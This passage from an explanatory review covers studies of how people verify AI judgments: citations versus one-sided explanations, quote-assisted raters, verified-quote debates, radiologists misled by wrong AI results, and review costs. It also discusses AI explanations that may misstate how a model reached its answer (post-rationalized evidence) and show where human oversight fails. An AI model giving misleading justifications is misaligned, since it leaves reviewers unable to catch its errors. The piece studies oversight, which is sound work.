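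The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. The result therefore shows the danger of presenting a one-sided argument as an independent check. Explanations that argue both sides might do less harm. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that they reduced overreliance, but people became less accurate when the one-sided explanation had been right.

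Blanchard and colleagues report that, in the studies they reviewed, source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers, such as a location, with synthesized ones, which list or summarize several facts. One correct synthesized answer stated that feeding predators had cut nest losses from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

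People judged synthesized answers less accurately than simple ones. Accuracy on simple answers was similar in all three groups, but on synthesized answers, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations, by 0.57 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people given passages, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08).

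People given passages accepted fewer synthesized answers than people given the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain every fact in a summary, and some people may have rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

### Quotes when the AI is unsure

These participants judged every answer, but an organization may want people to review only the cases in which the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI rater that searched the web, selected exact quotes and judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched the most common one.

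The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested ten ways of presenting these harder sentences to people, with about 72 raters in each group. Some raters got no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

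Raters who saw only the search results and quotes were the most accurate, at 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, so the evidence at least didn't lower it. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

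In a later round, the raters had more practice, and those without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. Quotes no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than those working alone. Evidence that helps new reviewers may therefore not help experienced ones.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using a majority vote of human raters. This was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotes. The quotes may account for only part of the two-point gain, because the raters who saw them worked in a later round, when many may have had more practice, and unassisted raters reached 90.3% in the last round.

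### Debates with verified quotes

A genuine quote can still mislead, because someone chose what to quote. One claim in *Show me the evidence* was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a shortened sentence. The full sentence said that poorly placed windmills may never repay that energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Two opponents could each quote half of the full sentence accurately. Software could confirm both quotes but not determine which half answers the question.

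In one of their ten conditions, Jain and colleagues showed raters two full AI outputs, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Software guaranteed that the quotes in both came from the web pages they cited, so raters had to weigh one selection of real evidence against another.

The debate caused no detectable overreliance, but raters who saw it were only about as accurate as those without help, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. They were significantly less accurate than raters who saw one set of quotes without any argument. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate. Seeing both sides may have kept raters from accepting an argument, whether it was right or wrong.

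This was a very limited form of debate, because neither side could reply to the other or point out its omissions. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Their raters could search the web, which may have left the debaters with little to add. The result is weak evidence against longer debates about documents the judge can't read. But it does show that verified quotes on both sides aren't enough to make people more accurate.

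### Marked regions in medical images

Medical AI often marks the suspicious part of an image with a box or colored overlay. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a box protects doctors from wrong advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

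The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had invented and presented as the output of real AI programs. These results were wrong for 12 images, with four cancers labeled "normal" and eight healthy patients labeled "abnormal". The table shows the radiologists' errors on those 12 images. It leaves out one radiologist who didn't fully believe the cover story.

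| Session | Missed cancers | Unneeded follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI without a box, result saved in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI without a box, result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI with a box, result saved | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice led radiologists to miss cancers that they had found on their own, and the box undid less than half of the damage. With the box, they missed significantly fewer cancers than without it (*p* = 0.04), but the drop in unneeded follow-ups wasn't significant (*p* = 0.19).

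The box appeared only when the AI reported something abnormal, so it can't have pointed to the cancers the AI missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without a box. Another possible explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. Five radiologists and four images also make only 20 readings, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is only two or three readings. The boxes had no reliable benefit on the eight false alarms, where a radiologist could look inside the box and see that nothing was wrong.

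Other studies suggest that marks on an image have a clearer effect on where doctors look than on what they decide. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammograms, radiologists made a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Radiologists given heatmaps, which mark image regions in color, consulted them frequently, often before reading the suggestion. But the size of the errors didn't differ significantly between groups given different kinds of help.

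*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recorded where people looked while they read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people who had explanations they could verify looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent more time looking at the X-ray. They were also less likely to accept the advice without checking. There was weaker evidence that they rejected more of the wrong advice.

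Marking the regions a model relied on may also affect how confident doctors are. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their average confidence fell by 0.154 if they saw which regions it had relied on, and by 0.056 if they saw only its prediction. When the AI was right, their average confidence rose by 0.409 with the regions and 0.296 without them. In both cases, confidence moved further in the right direction when clinicians saw the regions, but the uncertainty in these averages is large.

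These studies give some reason to think that marks encourage doctors to look at the image again, but little evidence that the marks help them catch the AI's errors. A fair test would need more readers and a random order of sessions. It would also report false alarms with a mark separately from missed findings, where the AI has marked nothing.

### The cost of reviewing 1,000 judgments

The value of evidence to an organization depends on how many judgments people check and how many errors they catch. Suppose a system makes 1,000 judgments and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. Reviewers choose judgments at random and correct every error they catch. The number of errors left is then:

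errors left = 50 × (1 − share checked × catch rate)

The next table uses the unrounded figures for time per check and rejection rates from Irons and colleagues' experiment. False alarms are correct judgments that the reviewer rejects.

| Review | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% of judgments, with passages | 0.9 | 4 | 46 | 15 |
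| 50% of judgments, with passages | 4.6 | 20 | 30 | 75 |
| All judgments, with passages | 9.2 | 40 | 10 | 151 |
| All judgments, with full documents | 12.7 | 37 | 13 | 87 |
| All judgments, with model explanations | 7.1 | 20 | 30 | 18 |

If people check only a tenth of the judgments, about as often as Ding and colleagues' participants looked at citations, nearly all the errors remain no matter how good the evidence is. Checking half the judgments using passages catches as many errors as checking all of them using explanations, and takes about two and a half hours less.

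Reviewers who check every judgment with passages reject 191 judgments, 151 of which are correct. Someone has to look at all 191 again, perhaps with the full document, which could use up the time the passages saved. Such false alarms were less of a problem in the experiment itself because 30% of its answers were wrong. When errors are rare, even a fairly careful reviewer rejects more correct judgments than wrong ones.

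Reviewers can find more errors by checking the AI's least confident judgments than by checking a random sample, if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The figures that Jain and colleagues report imply that the least confident 15% of sentences contained about 47% of the AI's errors (111 of 236). If the same held here, the 150 least confident judgments would include about 23 of the 50 errors, while a random sample of that size would include seven or eight. Their raters caught 64% of the errors on such sentences when they had quotes, and at that rate reviewers would catch about 15 of the 23. The remaining 27 of the 50 errors would be among the more confident judgments, which nobody would review.

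The hours in the table are probably too low for difficult work. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study checked answers against short, readable articles, and a typical wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Canada. Jain and colleagues' raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour because they often had to search the web. At that speed, 1,000 judgments would take about 70 hours. The catch rates may be too high, because a reviewer who finds one error in every 20 judgments may pay less attention than one who finds an error in every three or four.

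### Auditing evidence instead of redoing the task

When a model provides a quote or crop, a reviewer can decide whether it supports the judgment instead of redoing the task. Irons and colleagues connect this change to research on other kinds of automation, where people often benefited when a machine gathered information for them but became worse at noticing errors when it also recommended a decision. Their own results fit this pattern, since the passages only provided information, while the explanations were arguments for an answer.

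An audit of this kind starts from what the system found, so it can miss evidence that the system left out. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the most dangerous errors were four cancers that the AI had called normal. The AI marked no region to audit in those cases, so a radiologist could catch the cancers only by reading the whole X-ray, which is the original task. When the radiologists read the X-rays without AI, they almost never missed these cancers.

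Some reviews can combine the two approaches. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. An organization could have reviewers decide first on a random sample of judgments, including ones the AI is confident about. This would take longer, but it would let the organization estimate how many errors the faster audits miss.

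Reviewers may also benefit from continuing to practice the original task. Jain and colleagues' raters became much more accurate with experience, until the AI's quotes no longer helped them. None of these studies tested what happens to reviewers who spend months only auditing evidence. Most participants were members of the public paid for short online tasks, so professional reviewers who know their documents well might catch more errors.

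### Whether reviewers can spot post-rationalized evidence

None of these user studies tests whether people can distinguish evidence that produced a judgment from evidence that a system attached afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that a persuasive explanation may give people unjustified confidence if it misstates how the model reached its decision. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described a heatmap as reassuring "because I can see what it saw". The heatmap may show what the model relied on, but the radiologist can't confirm this by looking at it.

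People can catch errors using evidence that had no influence on the answer. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, software chose passages after the answers existed, by searching for paragraphs with similar wording. People who saw these passages rejected about four in five wrong answers.

Researchers could test whether people can spot post-rationalized evidence by first altering or removing each cited passage to find out which ones affect the model's answer. They could then show people the original answers and citations, and ask which passages the model had used. The passages it used and those it didn't would need to support the answers equally well, because otherwise people could succeed just by noticing which passages were poor evidence.
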